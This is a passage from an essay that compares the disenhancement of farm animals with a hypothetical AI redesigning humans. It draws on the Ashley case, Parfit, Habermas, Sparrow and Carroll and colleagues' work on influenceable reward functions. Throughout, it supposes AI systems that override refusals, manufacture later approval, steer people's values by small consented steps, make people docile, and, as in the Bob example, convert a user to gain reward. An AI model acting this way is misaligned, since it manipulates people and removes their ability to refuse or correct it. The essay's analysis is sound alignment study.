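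Gunther and Diekema grant that easier care may look like a benefit to the parents, but argue that Ashley gains from it too. People will move a lighter child more often, which gives her more stimulation and company and fewer medical complications. Her parents can hold her instead of using a hoist, take her on outings, and perhaps keep her at home for longer. Ashley would never have had the advantages that tall people tend to have in earning money and finding partners, so she did not lose them. The main medical risk was blood clots, which Gunther and Diekema judged no worse than the risks of other treatments such children receive.

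This partly resembles the case for disenhancing hens, because the treatment fits a body to the conditions of its care and also benefits the carers. But Ashley is human, and her parents had no commercial motive. Her case therefore helps to separate the question of consent from those of species and the farmer's motive.

Defenders of the treatment mostly judge it by Ashley's wellbeing. Earp and colleagues find it plausible that limiting her growth was in her interests, though they say people may question parts of the treatment and the motives behind it. The essay *Disability* reaches a similar conclusion, provided the claims about her wellbeing are correct.

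Twenty years after the case report, Diekema adds in *Ashley Revisited* that doing nothing would also have had consequences for Ashley, and that parents should usually decide when reasonable people disagree about a child's interests. He reports that the committee included a member who used a wheelchair and lifts at home. Ashley is now 28 and lives with her parents, who say she is thriving and are still glad they can carry her.

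The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD), a professional body, restated its opposition in May 2026. Its *Growth Attenuation* describes the treatment as a medical answer to a social problem and criticizes a lack of respect for Ashley's autonomy. It also cites a legal investigation that found the surgery broke state law because nobody had obtained a court order. The association knows of no studies that followed treated children to see how they fared. Diekema also regrets the lack of good research on outcomes, although he thinks at least several hundred children have had the treatment. He blames controversy and legal threats for driving the practice underground.

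The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has similar disabilities, objects to the assumption that Ashley will always have the mind of a baby. In IJFAB's *No More Ashley Treatments*, a letter on a feminist bioethics site, she writes that Sesha has moved on from children's television characters to Beethoven and Bob Dylan, and grieves when someone she loves dies. Kittay suspects that people accept the treatment only for this group because they think its members will never know the difference. She points out that people once used the same reasoning to excuse institutions that marched residents naked to the showers and hosed them down. She would rather give families better equipment and more help.

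Diekema now accepts part of this concern. Doctors judge what patients understand largely by what they can express, and he thinks new ways of testing cognition may require doctors to reconsider which patients can take part in decisions. An AI could make a similar mistake about all humans if it assumed they were incapable of a real decision about redesign.

Ashley's case also shows that consent can't fully explain why people are protected from redesign. If the ability to consent were all that protected them, she would have no more protection than a hen, which hardly anybody in the debate believes. Even Gunther and Diekema wanted a panel of specialists to examine every case. Kittay and Kittay, critics of Ashley's treatment, object to making rationality the test of dignity in *Whose Convenience?*, a reply to Peter Singer.

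Some people would say that Ashley has this protection simply because she is human. Others would say she has it because she has feelings and a life of her own, in which case hens may have some of it too. Consent gives a strong reason not to redesign competent adults against their will, but it doesn't settle what people may do to those who can't consent.

### Approval afterwards

People are sometimes grateful later for something they resisted, but this does not show that an AI could redesign people first and ask them later. A child who screams at a vaccination may thank her parents when she is older, and someone who fought off a rescuer may be grateful the next morning.

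In *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, a comic novel from 1980, Douglas Adams describes a cow-like animal bred to want to be eaten and to be able to say so clearly. It walks up to the diners' table and recommends parts of its own body. One diner, Arthur, is appalled and asks for a salad. Another says that eating this animal is better than eating one that doesn't want to be eaten.

Adams's cow is an extreme kind of disenhanced animal. Unlike Hubert, it understands the proposal and gives permission in plain words. Yet its permission doesn't reassure Arthur, because the people who wanted to eat it also chose what it would want, and so settled its answer before anyone asked.

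A disenhanced cow never had an earlier self whose wishes the breeders could ignore. In this respect it is closer to people not yet born than to a woman whom an AI alters, who had wishes before the change and may have stated them. But if the AI built her later approval into the change, that approval has the same defect as the cow's.

Probability explains why. Before anyone asks her, suppose the change is as likely to have been good for her as bad. After she approves, the odds become:

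odds that it was good = odds beforehand × (chance she approves if it was good ÷ chance she approves if it was bad)

Suppose a patient has a knee operation that doesn't affect her judgment. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that she will approve of it 90% of the time if it helped and 10% of the time if it didn't. If the odds that it helped were even beforehand, her approval raises them to 9 to 1. But if an AI makes her approve whatever it has done, she will approve 100% of the time in either case, so her approval is no evidence that the AI helped her, and the odds stay even.

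Many real changes fall in between. A treatment for depression may affect both a woman's life and her opinion of it, but few people would dismiss her gratitude as a product of the drug. She may have wanted to recover all along, and her recovery probably meets standards she held before she became ill. A reversible change would allow a better test. If the AI undid it and the person, remembering both conditions, still wanted it back, that preference would be much stronger evidence.

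In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a case that raises a related problem for theories of welfare. Someone offers to make your life better by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose, and you will always have enough of the drug to satisfy it at once. Neither the desire nor the dose is pleasant or painful, though the desire would become very painful if you had to wait. The rest of your life will go on as before.

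Hardly anyone would want the addictive drug in Parfit's example, even if the supply never ran out. Yet over 40 years it would add about 14,600 strong desires and satisfy every one, so it would greatly increase a person's welfare if welfare were the total of satisfied desires. The example suggests that a better theory would consider what a person prefers for her life as a whole, and most people would prefer a life without the addiction.

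An AI that counted satisfied wants could therefore raise its score by giving people wants that are easy to satisfy. Counting only people's preferences about their whole lives would rule out Parfit's drug, but the AI could alter those preferences too and make the addict glad to be an addict. To avoid this, it would have to give weight to what she wanted before the injection.

### Agreeing to every step

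Asking before every change doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Soares's aliens agree to each change in turn and still end up in a state they would have refused at the start. The AI doesn't have to lie to them or force them, because each new request goes to aliens already altered by the changes they accepted earlier.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a woman's ambition stands at 100. She will always accept a change that lowers it by no more than 5 points from its current level, but at the start she would have refused to let it fall below 70. Each year the AI offers to lower it by 5 points, and she accepts. After 20 years she has no ambition left. She consented to every change, but from the seventh year onwards each one took her to a level she would originally have refused.

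An AI could avoid this by comparing each offer with her original limit and stopping at 70. But a strict rule like this would also prevent changes that people ordinarily welcome. Many contented parents, for example, would have been horrified at 19 by the people they have become. The rule would stop people from changing their minds about important things whenever their younger selves would have disapproved.

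The difference may lie in what the AI knows. When a woman drifts away from her ambitions over 20 years, usually no one around her foresaw the result. An AI that can predict where its offers lead can tell her at the start, so that her first yes is consent to all the changes. If it doesn't tell her, she has consented to losing 5 points without understanding that she would lose 100. If it can't predict the result, it can at least say so and leave longer gaps between offers.

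This makes Soares's example much weaker, but only if the AI wants people to understand what they are agreeing to. An AI that only wanted people to accept every offer would have no reason to tell them what the offers would lead to.

### A kind master

An AI that always asked for consent might still leave people unfree. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) opens with a remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that if we're lucky the computers "might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow argues that humans should reject being kept as pets, even by kind owners.

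He relies on the republican theory of freedom, a tradition in political philosophy that Philip Pettit has revived. According to Pettit, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the stronger party to take account of the other's interests as the other sees them. A slave with a gentle master is still a slave, because the master could stop being gentle. In the same way, people would depend on a superintelligence's goodwill even if it never interfered with them.

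A democratic state also has great power over its citizens, but they can contest its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Sparrow thinks people would have no such check on a superintelligence, because those who expect a superintelligence to emerge also think it could defeat attempts to limit its power.

Sparrow expects people to pander to a powerful AI, as pets try to please their owners, for fear that it might turn against them. Someone who knows that the AI would like her to be calmer may agree to the change to please it, even if it has never threatened anyone. By Pepper and Healey's standard, assent requires a genuine opportunity to refuse, and consent surely requires at least as much. Even if the AI sincerely intended to respect a refusal, people would have to believe that it would before they could refuse freely.

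One reply is that a friendly AI would carry out people's decisions instead of deciding for them. Sparrow agrees that AI can be a useful tool in this way, but he thinks people would still be at the mercy of a superintelligence because they could not force it to keep obeying.

A better reply is that the AI's design might make it unable to want to act against people's interests. Pettit's definition of domination requires the power to be arbitrary. If the design forced the AI to follow people's interests as people themselves saw them, its power would arguably not be arbitrary, and they would be free. Sparrow accepts that preserving freedom would require something like this, but he doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. He also warns that a fixed idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own.

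This reply seems right in principle, and it makes much of the dispute a question of engineering. But it wouldn't help an AI with a weak welfare term. Such an AI follows people's interests as the AI defines them, so its power would be arbitrary in Pettit's sense even if the AI were generous.

Healey and Pepper (2025), in *Pets, Power and Legitimacy*, make a similar complaint on behalf of actual pets. They think that animals have an interest in controlling their own lives, even though they can't reflect on their values, and that owners' power over them is illegitimate. A dog's need for care doesn't justify its owner's power, they argue, because people can't justify their power by a need that they culpably created. They compare doing so to pushing a child into a pond to take charge of the rescue. Likewise, an AI that had made humans helpless couldn't use their helplessness to justify ruling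 them.

They conclude that there is a strong moral reason to end pet keeping, which most dog owners will find hard to accept. But if that conclusion is even partly right, subjection is bad for animals as well as for humans, and it doesn't separate the two cases as sharply as consent does. Subjection also differs from redesign, because on Sparrow's account a superintelligence that left everyone as they were would still dominate them. Some people might accept domination in return for enough safety and comfort. Sparrow himself allows that there might be circumstances in which humans should agree to become an AI's pets.

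### Would an AI care whether people agreed?

Consent counts heavily against the moral half of the comparison. A competent adult who refuses redesign has a complaint that no hen can make, and making that person happier or grateful doesn't answer it. Someone who accepts disenhanced hens can therefore still condemn an AI that alters people against their will. If only welfare matters, the complaint has no weight of its own, but many people would take that as a reason to reject the welfare-only view.

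None of this makes redesign less likely unless the AI's goals give consent some weight, because an AI could understand consent and still override it. Gunther and Diekema recall that in the late 19th and early 20th centuries many people classed as mentally disabled were sterilised against their will, even though they could often have lived independently, married and raised children. The officials responsible lived in societies that understood consent, but they gave more weight to what they believed was good for society.

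It also matters what kind of weight the AI gives to consent. Suppose an AI offers to remove the anxiety of 1,000 people, and 300 accept and 700 refuse. An AI that treats refusals as final will alter only the 300, while one that ignores consent will alter all 1,000. An AI that wants as many people as possible to approve of what it has done will also alter all 1,000, and will make sure that they approve afterwards. An AI that requires consent beforehand, however obtained, will leave the 700 alone at first and then start persuading them.

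Humans can also resist in ways that hens can't. They can hide, organise, or sabotage the machines, which might stop an AI that is still fairly weak. A superintelligence would probably find resistance only a nuisance. If it had to worry about rebellion, it would have another reason to make people docile, as a breeder has with bulls.

The slight reluctance might restrain a very rich AI only if it were a reluctance to overrule people. An AI that merely disliked hearing people object could make sure that nobody objected.

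## What if the AI designs new people instead of altering living ones?

An AI could leave every living person as they are and change only the people who come next. Breeders mostly work this way already, by choosing which animals will be the parents of the next generation. *Farm Animals Are Long Away from Natural Behavior*, a review of research on livestock, describes how selection has pushed farm animals towards docility and patience, and calls their present characters a human construct.

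If an AI designed new people instead of altering living ones, they could not refuse, because they would not exist yet. The AI could also give them traits that no treatment could give an adult, since some traits depend on how the brain develops before birth. The main drawback is that unaltered people would take about 120 years to die out if the AI started with the next births. An AI that expected to last for millions of years could easily wait that long. A faint reluctance to overrule people might therefore protect those already alive but not their descendants.

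### A hen that was never sighted

People who defend blind hens usually say that the hens are better off. In a 2011 reply to Thompson, the philosopher Clare Palmer argued that this can't be literally true of hens bred to be blind, even if they suffer less than sighted ones. Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. To harm a hen is to make her worse off than she would otherwise have been, and to benefit her is to make her better off.
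2. A breeder who wants blind hens pairs different birds from a breeder who wants sighted ones, so different eggs and sperm meet.
3. A hen bred blind therefore never had a chance to be sighted. If the breeder had chosen otherwise, she would not exist, and some other hen would.
4. If her life is worth living, existing has not made her worse off.
5. So breeding her blind did not harm her.

This is a version of the non-identity problem, the difficulty of saying that a choice harmed someone who would not have existed without it. In a standard human example, a woman has a short illness that is likely to disable any child she conceives now. If she waited three months, she could expect a healthy child. Most people think she should wait, but if she doesn't, the child she has can't say that waiting would have been better for him, because a different child would have been born.

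According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, the problem became well known in the early 1980s through the work of Parfit, James Woodward and Gregory Kavka. Kavka's example, which the blog post *The Ethics of Procreation* (2010) retells, is closer to farming. A couple who want a $50,000 yacht sign a contract to conceive a child and hand him over as a slave. The master is fairly enlightened, and the child grows up glad to be alive. The couple have done something terrible, even though the child would never have been born without the contract.

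If, as Palmer argues, the breeder's choice can't harm the blind hen, it can't benefit her either, so nobody can defend it as a kindness to her. Palmer applies the same reasoning to pedigree dogs with unavoidable health problems in *Does Breeding a Bulldog Harm It*. She accepts that breeding them still seems wrong to many people, even though no particular dog is worse off for it.

The fourth step may fail if conditions on a farm are bad enough. If a caged hen's life contains more misery than anything else, creating her may be bad for her whether or not she can see. A generous AI could easily give the people it designed lives worth living, so the argument is a better defense of the AI than of the farmer.

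Whether a change can harm anyone also depends heavily on timing. Suppose a farmer feeds ordinary hens a chemical that blinds the embryos in their eggs. Those chicks would otherwise have hatched with sight, so the chemical can harm or benefit them. Palmer admits that most people would see no moral difference between this flock and one bred blind. Likewise, an AI that edited a couple's embryo would be changing someone who was already developing, while an AI that chose which sperm met which egg would be deciding who existed. It seems odd that an AI could escape blame by switching from the first method to the second, which suggests that people object to more than harm to individuals.

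### Rights and better outcomes

Appeals to rights don't easily explain what is wrong with designing new beings. As Sandøe and colleagues explain, arguments from animal rights normally apply to animals that already exist. A farmer who blinds sighted hens violates their rights on this view, because those hens lose a capacity they had. A hen bred blind loses nothing, and before her conception there was nobody whose rights the breeder could violate. A rights theorist can still object to keeping hens for their eggs at all, but that objection applies equally to sighted hens. Some philosophers say that children have a right to an open future, but the same problem arises if nobody holds that right when the designer makes the choice.

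Whatever we conclude about the contract, Kavka's slave still has a complaint, because he has a right from birth not to be a slave and his master violates it every day. But an AI with a weak welfare term might not need the people it designed for anything. If it only made contented people and looked after them, a rights theorist would have no later exploitation to condemn, unless living under the AI's power is itself a wrong, as Sparrow thinks.

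Another approach is to judge outcomes without asking whom they are better for. A flock that suffers less is then a better flock, and the woman should wait three months. But this also gives a designer a lot of freedom. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 billion people have an average welfare of 70, for a total of 700 billion. Replacing them with 10 billion designed people at 90 would raise the total to 900 billion. Replacing them with 100 billion people at 10 would raise it to 1,000 billion, although each of those lives would be much worse. Parfit called this kind of conclusion "repugnant". Adding up welfare also gives no reason for the replacements to be human.

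*Animal Disenhancement in Moral Context* instead objects to what disenhancement does to the relationship between farmers and their animals. It draws on the ecofeminist idea of a "logic of domination", in which one group uses its supposed superiority to justify ruling another. This idea explains well what is wrong with a couple who would sell a child for a yacht. Palmer doubts that such explanations cover disenhancement in general, because a breeder could pursue it with humility and compassion. An AI that sincerely wanted people to do well would resemble the compassionate breeder more than the couple.

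### Does human nature deserve respect?

The philosopher Bernard Rollin bases what people owe animals on their telos. He takes the word from Aristotle and uses it to mean the nature of a kind of animal and the needs that follow from it. In *Ethical and Societal Issues Occasioned by Xenotransplantation* (2020), he calls it "the pigness of a pig". He thinks telos matters even more than the ability to feel pain, and mentions that some animals caught in steel traps chew off their own legs to escape.

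Rollin sees no moral problem in changing animals' nature, or telos, if the change would make them happier and doesn't harm or endanger others. In a 1995 passage that Sandøe and colleagues quote, he writes, "Telos is not sacred; what is sacred are the interests that follow from it."

Rollin also proposed a principle called the conservation of welfare. *Prioritizing the protection of welfare in gene-edited livestock* restates it as a rule that modified animals, other than those used in research, should suffer no more than their parent stock did. The rule avoids the non-identity problem because it compares two generations, so nobody has to ask whether a particular hen could have had a better life. But the parents may have been miserable, and the rule would allow a flock that suffered only slightly less than its caged parents.

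Webster argues against the welfare-only view with the examples of blind hens and pigs engineered to lose their sentience. He thinks a sow's stall insults her telos even if nobody can show that she is stressed. Sandøe and colleagues reply that neutering a cat takes something from that cat, but a hen bred blind has a different telos from a sighted hen, and her breeder hasn't disrespected it. To condemn the breeder, Webster would have to say that the ancestral nature deserves respect even when its loss matters to no animal. Sandøe and colleagues find that the writers who suggest this haven't really defended it.

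Many members of the public seem to agree with Webster. *Public Perceptions Regarding Genomic Technologies Applied to Breeding Farm Animals* reports that most focus group participants thought breeding to change an animal's temperament violated its nature. One suggested that aggression might be useful to a pig. But people have been breeding animals for temperament for thousands of years, and it's hard to say which version of their nature deserves protection. Thaldar (2025), in *Existentialism and My ‘Postwolf’ Dachshund*, asks whether his dog Zazu has lost his "authentic wolfness". Zazu has short legs and a temperament suited to company, but it's difficult to see what he is missing.

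Rollin's position becomes uncomfortable when applied to humans. He says telos fits well with political theories that base human rights on human nature. Suppose an AI designed a woman who had no wish to speak her mind. She would have no interest in speaking freely that a right to free speech could protect. If she was also happier than her parents, the AI would have met Rollin's standard. He was writing about animals, and most people would probably want to apply his standard only to them.

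Webster's position seems more attractive when applied to humans, but it's unclear what it would protect. Human nature includes cruelty and jealousy, which few people would insist on preserving. Bovenkerk (2020), in *Ethical perspectives on modifying animals*, observes that objections not based on welfare depend on ideas of the good life that people fundamentally disagree about. Thaldar, following the existentialist Jean-Paul Sartre, doubts that humans have a fixed essence. He thinks people make themselves through their choices, starting from conditions they didn't choose.

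But even on Thaldar's view, a designer could take away the important ability to question what one has been given. No breeder can deprive a hen of this ability, because hens never had it. A narrower form of respect for human nature could protect only this ability. It would allow an AI to design people who resist disease, but not people too contented to wonder whether they should be different.

### Habermas on designed people

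The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), makes an objection that applies only to humans. He was writing about parents who might one day choose their children's genes. A daughter whose parents push her towards music through words and expectations can argue with them, even if only years later, but she can't argue with a gene they chose for her. She also can't change places with her designers, because she can't choose their genes in return.

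Habermas fears that a person who learned that someone had chosen her dispositions might no longer see herself as the sole author of her life, or as her designer's equal. He accepts that the designer would violate no existing person's rights, but the harm to the future person's view of herself would affect whether she could make full use of her own. He makes an exception for preventing extreme suffering, because a designer can reasonably assume that anyone would consent to being spared it.

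In *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, Wienmeister (2022) argues that Habermas cares whether anyone chose a person's traits, not which traits she has. As *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom* explains, he thinks a person can see herself as more than the product of her upbringing only if she can trace herself back to something that came before that upbringing. Wienmeister's reading is more convincing than Thaldar's, which classes Habermas as someone who wants to preserve a human essence.

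The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Thomas McCarthy asked why chance should be any better than choice, since a child controls neither. Habermas answers that the child can demand reasons for a choice. If her parents gave her a talent for mathematics and she would rather have been an athlete, she can blame them in a way that she could not blame luck.

The most serious difficulty for Habermas is that parents and schools already shape children without their consent. Thaldar gives medical treatment, schooling and religion as examples. Habermas considers a child whose parents drilled her in tennis before she was old enough to accept or refuse. He concedes that this may be as irreversible as a genetic change, and concludes that such training is objectionable too. That is consistent, but nobody grows up without some irreversible influence. A child can't choose her first language, and we don't think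 this stops her from being the author of her life. Being the author of one's life must therefore be compatible with a good deal of shaping by others.

An AI would still differ from parents in scale. Millions of parents want different things for their children and often fail to get them, while a single AI could give a whole generation the same temperament and rarely fail. A girl whose parents raised her to be obedient can meet peers who were raised differently, but if an AI had made her whole generation obedient, she would have no such peers to meet.

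Habermas's worry about equality is weaker when the designer is an AI. He allows that people can feel free if they owe their beginning to God or nature, because neither is another person who might have chosen differently for them. A superintelligence would choose people's traits, but it would hardly be their peer. If it designed everyone, people could still be one another's equals, and they would not have been the AI's equals even if it had not designed them.

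His doubts about human foresight also matter less when an AI does the designing. He points out that parents can't know whether even a brilliant memory will help their child, since being unable to forget can be a curse. A superintelligence could presumably predict the effects much better than parents.

Habermas agrees that his objection would no longer apply if the person could painlessly undo the change. An AI might therefore let people revise their design when they grew up. *Palliative Farming*, a paper about drugging farm animals to relieve their suffering, favours drugs for a similar reason, since a farmer can vary the dose, limit how long it is given and treat only some animals. But if the AI had also designed people not to want any revision, the offer would mean no more than the permission given by Adams's cow, which was bred to want to be eaten.

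Habermas discusses a person designed "from the ground up", who has no identity apart from the design and so can't object that it interfered with her. He thinks other people can object on her behalf. This seems right if the AI has made her unable to disagree with it, but if she can question her design and change what she dislikes, it's much less clear what they would be objecting to.

### What living people can ask for

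Humans, unlike hens, often care a great deal about who comes after them, and some of their wishes have obvious moral weight. An AI that edited a couple's embryo after they had refused would clearly wrong them, and secretly making them infertile would be at least as bad. Thaldar's observation that parents routinely decide for their children also supports the couple, since someone has to decide for a child who can't, and the AI has no obvious claim to do so.

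An AI could change the species while respecting every couple's decision, by offering edits and letting parents choose. One couple might want a baby who sleeps through the night, and another a child without her father's anxiety. Habermas worries about a "genetic supermarket", in which many private choices add up to a change nobody voted for. If the AI also advised the parents, it could steer the combined result without overruling anyone.

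Alternatively, the AI could grow people from genomes it had written and leave human families alone. No parent could then complain about what it had done to their child. Living people could object only to sharing the world with these newcomers and eventually being succeeded by them.

That objection can look like what Carlsmith calls a meddling preference. A devout villager in 1600 might have been horrified to learn that her descendants would be atheists, but few people think she was entitled to prevent it. It's hard to see why we would be any more entitled to decide what people in 2400 are like.

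However, the villager's descendants gave up her religion themselves, after arguing about it for centuries. If an AI had designed them to find religion boring, they would have lost it without considering whether it was true. Living people can reasonably ask that their successors be free to make up their own minds, even if they reach different conclusions. Habermas similarly thinks a culture can survive only by convincing new generations who are able to reject it, and he opposes "nature reserves" that would keep it going regardless. This view would rule out designing people to preserve a tradition as well as designing them to abandon it.

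Some people would still regret the end of unaltered humanity, even if its successors were free and happy. One reply is that a kind has no feelings, so its disappearance can't be bad for it. Dogs and chickens may make the loss seem smaller than it is, because wolves and jungle fowl still exist. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died out in the 17th century, and many people think that was a real loss, even though it doesn't bother cattle. An AI could prevent such a loss by keeping a few million unaltered humans, but this wouldn't satisfy a couple outside that group who wanted unaltered grandchildren.

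People designed by an AI can't say that it overrode their wishes, but parents whose embryos it edited without permission can. Someone who only dislikes the thought of being succeeded by such people has a weaker complaint, more like a citizen's claim to a say in a public decision than a patient's right to refuse treatment. So a person who accepts disenhanced hens can still condemn an AI that takes over human reproduction. It would be harder for her to condemn one that created happy, independent-minded people after the living had agreed to it.

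Whether an AI would wait for that agreement depends partly on whose wishes it counts. If it counts only the wishes of people alive at the time, it can make the new people as soon as the last objector has died. People sometimes do better by respecting the wishes of the dead, as when they carry out a will. An AI that did the same could not avoid an objection by waiting for the objectors to die.

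## Does it matter that humans can say what they value?

A will can guide people after its author's death because she could put her wishes into words, which hens can't do. If an AI judged improvements by what people have said they value, instead of by its own standard, step 2 of the comparison would fail.

### What a lame chicken can convey

Animals reveal some of what they want. In a preference test, a researcher offers an animal two or more options and records which it picks. Meat chickens, for example, often go lame. In *Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens*, Danbury and colleagues (2000) taught lame and sound birds to tell apart two feeds of different colours, one containing the painkiller carprofen, and then offered both at once. The lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than the sound birds, and the lamer a bird was, the larger the share of drugged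 feed it ate.

This result may not be reliable. *Effects of carprofen, meloxicam and butorphanol on broiler chickens' performance* reports that a 2011 study failed to replicate it. Caplen, Baker and colleagues (2013), in *Thermal nociception as a measure of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug effectiveness*, add that the birds differed in how much they ate and that individual birds' lameness varied. By the end of the trial, the lame birds had no more carprofen in their blood than the sound ones, which is hard to explain if they had been choosing to take more of it.

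Other experiments support the idea that lame chickens are in pain. In *Effect of carprofen on lameness in broiler chickens*, sound birds crossed an obstacle course in about 11 seconds with or without the painkiller carprofen. Lame birds took about 34 seconds without it and 18 with it. But carprofen also reduces inflammation, so some of the birds may have walked faster because their joints worked better. In *Positive affective state induced by opioid analgesia in laying hens*, Nasr, Browne and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem by studying where hens chose to be. They trained 35 hens with broken keel bones and 12 without to associate one place with an opioid painkiller and another with salt water. The hens with fractures came to prefer the place they associated with the painkiller.

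Rats make similar choices. *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* describes experiments in which rats with arthritis drank painkillers, while healthy rats preferred sugar solution.

These tests are better evidence about suffering than a reflex is, because choosing a feed or a place suggests that the animal minds the pain. In a reflex test, Caplen and colleagues inflamed one of each bird's leg joints and slowly warmed the skin nearby. Birds given salt water reacted at 42.7°C on average and birds given carprofen at 44.1°C, so the drug clearly made the leg less sensitive. But an animal that detected heat without minding it might also move its leg, just as rats with a damaged anterior cingulate still pull their paws away.

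Still, an animal can choose only among the options someone gives it, and usually only after it has experienced what they do. A lame chicken that picks the drugged feed probably wants to hurt less, but its choice doesn't show whether it would prefer a softer floor, legs that grew more slowly, or a brain that didn't mind pain. A researcher could test whether it prefers the softer floor, but nobody can let a chicken try out different genes and then choose.

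### What speech adds

A woman with a bad knee can take painkillers, as the chicken does. She can also explain that she takes them so she can walk to work, and that she would stop if they made her too drowsy to finish the book she is writing. If an AI offered to remove her capacity to mind pain, she could refuse without trying it first.

She can also have wishes about her own wishes. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish that she didn't. A preference test would show only that she smokes, so an AI that relied on it might bring her more cigarettes. If the AI asked her, it might learn that she wishes she didn't want them and help her to quit.

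Reasons are particularly useful because they apply to more than one choice. Suppose the woman turns down an AI's offer to write her book. If she gives no reason, the AI can't tell whether she dislikes its prose or wants to do the work herself. If she says the book would mean nothing to her unless she wrote it herself, the AI can predict that she would also refuse an injection that made her believe she had written it.

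What people say they value can also mislead. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, summarise research showing that people partly construct their preferences while answering questions about them. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even if the numbers are equivalent. Kanwal and Tran also divide preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments and abstract values. These can conflict, and a single answer may reflect only one of them.

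A superintelligence might not need people to tell it what they value. If it could work out what a woman wanted by examining her brain, it could perhaps do the same for a hen, and being able to speak would give humans much less of an advantage. The remaining difference would be that the woman has plans and opinions about what sort of person she should become, which a hen probably lacks.

Speech also affects blame. A farmer who bred blind hens after reading the 1985 study could say he honestly expected them to be happier. An AI couldn't make this excuse to a woman who had told it she didn't want to change. On the welfare-only view, though, her statement is only evidence about what would make her life go well, and an AI with better evidence could set it aside.

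### Knowing what people want and caring about it

People have known for some time that lame chickens are probably in pain. In 2013, thirteen years after the feed experiment, Caplen and colleagues cited a report that almost 30% of intensively reared meat chickens in the UK were lame. Better information about the birds' preferences might have helped a little, but the industry mainly lacked a strong enough reason to act on the information it already had.

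Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) imagines humans in the chickens' position, except that these humans can argue. A human spaceship meets the Super Happy People, aliens who are much more powerful than humans and can't bear human suffering. They propose to remove pain, embarrassment and heartbreak from human life, and offer to adopt some human values in return. The aliens listen to the humans' objections but continue with their plan. In one of the story's two endings, humans avoid the change only by destroying one of their own inhabited star systems.

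The Super Happy People care about humans far more than an AI with a weak welfare term would. They seem to understand the objections reasonably well, but they consider the suffering more important. The story shows that it is coherent for a redesigner to listen carefully to objections and then overrule them, though a story can't show how likely an AI is to behave this way.

Speech could even make redesign easier. A woman who explains why she opposes a change also reveals which arguments might persuade her and which fears an AI would have to calm. A breeder has no use for this kind of information, because changing hens through breeding doesn't require persuading them.

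People's ability to say what they value is therefore a problem for step 2 only if the AI already gives some weight to their own standards. The prediction that an AI would redesign people still holds for an AI that gives those standards no weight, however much people tell it.

### Which wishes count?

An AI that did try to follow people's values would have to decide what those values are. Thane Ruthenis lists several things "a human's values" could mean. They could be the urges active in someone's mind now, the goals she would state if asked immediately, or the goals she would write down after an hour's thought and a talk with friends. They could also be some combination of everything she has consciously or unconsciously learned to value, or the result of a very long process of reflection.

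These can differ a great deal. Suppose a woman is up late working on a novel that is going badly. Her strongest urge is to go to bed, but if somebody asked what she wanted, she would say to finish the novel. After an hour with her friends, she might write that she wanted to spend more time with her children. Unconsciously, she might mostly want to impress her father. After a century of reflection she might want something else, and Ruthenis points out that the result could depend on how the reflection was organised.

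The last item on his list is close to extrapolated volition, which is what a person would want if she knew more and had thought for longer. Soares points out that an AI might instead satisfy the preferences people reveal through their choices, state aloud, or hold before they have thought much about philosophy. Ruthenis gives an extreme example, in which an AI copies everyone's momentary mental state and fills the universe with copies frozen in bliss.

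The ordinary respect for autonomy that Christiano describes seems enough to rule out the frozen copies. The woman would object to becoming one whether the AI asked her now, after an hour or after a year, so the AI wouldn't need to know which answer should count. Another commenter adds that someone who cares about an alien's preferences can also care about how the alien would like to reflect on them, since that is a preference too.

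Respect for autonomy also offers a sensible answer when the readings conflict, as they do over the novel. The AI can leave the decision to her. But this becomes harder if it talks to her every day, because almost anything it says may affect her decision. Even an AI that isn't trying to change her will then need a way to judge the changes it causes.

### Scoring a change of values

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* formalizes this problem. In a standard model of decision-making, an AI takes an action, the world moves from one state to another, and a fixed reward function scores the step. The AI looks for the plan with the highest expected total score. Micah Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state to this model, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let the AI's actions change it. She may then judge the same event differently depending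 on what the AI has already done to her, so somebody has to decide which of her judgments count.

In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He does not want to see them at first, and scores the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. If the AI adds up his scores as he gives them, the total is positive after three exposures and keeps growing. The AI will therefore convert him, although he would have objected at the start.

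An example with invented numbers shows how different ways of scoring affect redesign. A woman has ten years to spend on a project. By her original values, she gets 6 points a year if an AI helps her and 4 if it leaves her alone. If it alters her to love idleness, she gets 10 points a year by her new values but 1 by her original ones. A lover of idleness would give the project 3 points a year with help and 2 without, since help leaves more free time. As with Bob, the year in which the AI changes her is scored by her original values.

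Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring. Here is what each implies for the woman, assuming that her values wouldn't have changed without the AI:

| Way of scoring | Whose judgment counts | Helping her | Altering her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hers in each year | 60 | 91 |
| Final | Hers at the end | 60 | 100 |
| Initial | Hers at the start | 60 | 10 |
| Natural shifts | Hers as it would have developed without the AI | 60 | 10 |
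| Constrained real-time | Hers in each year, but the AI may not change how her values develop | 60 | Forbidden |
| Myopic | Hers now, about this year only | 6 | 1 |
| Privileged | That of one set of values chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Unambiguous desirability | That of every self she could become, each of whom must do at least as well as if the AI left her alone | Allowed | Forbidden |

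Real-time scoring favours altering her because nine years at 10 points more than make up for one year at 1. The choice also depends on how far ahead the AI plans. Over two years, the total is 12 if the AI helps her and 11 if it alters her. Over three years, the totals are 18 and 21. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of values and a change that can't be undone. If a person's average score would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, an AI that uses real-time scoring and plans far enough ahead will make the change, and a superintelligence would presumably plan very far ahead.

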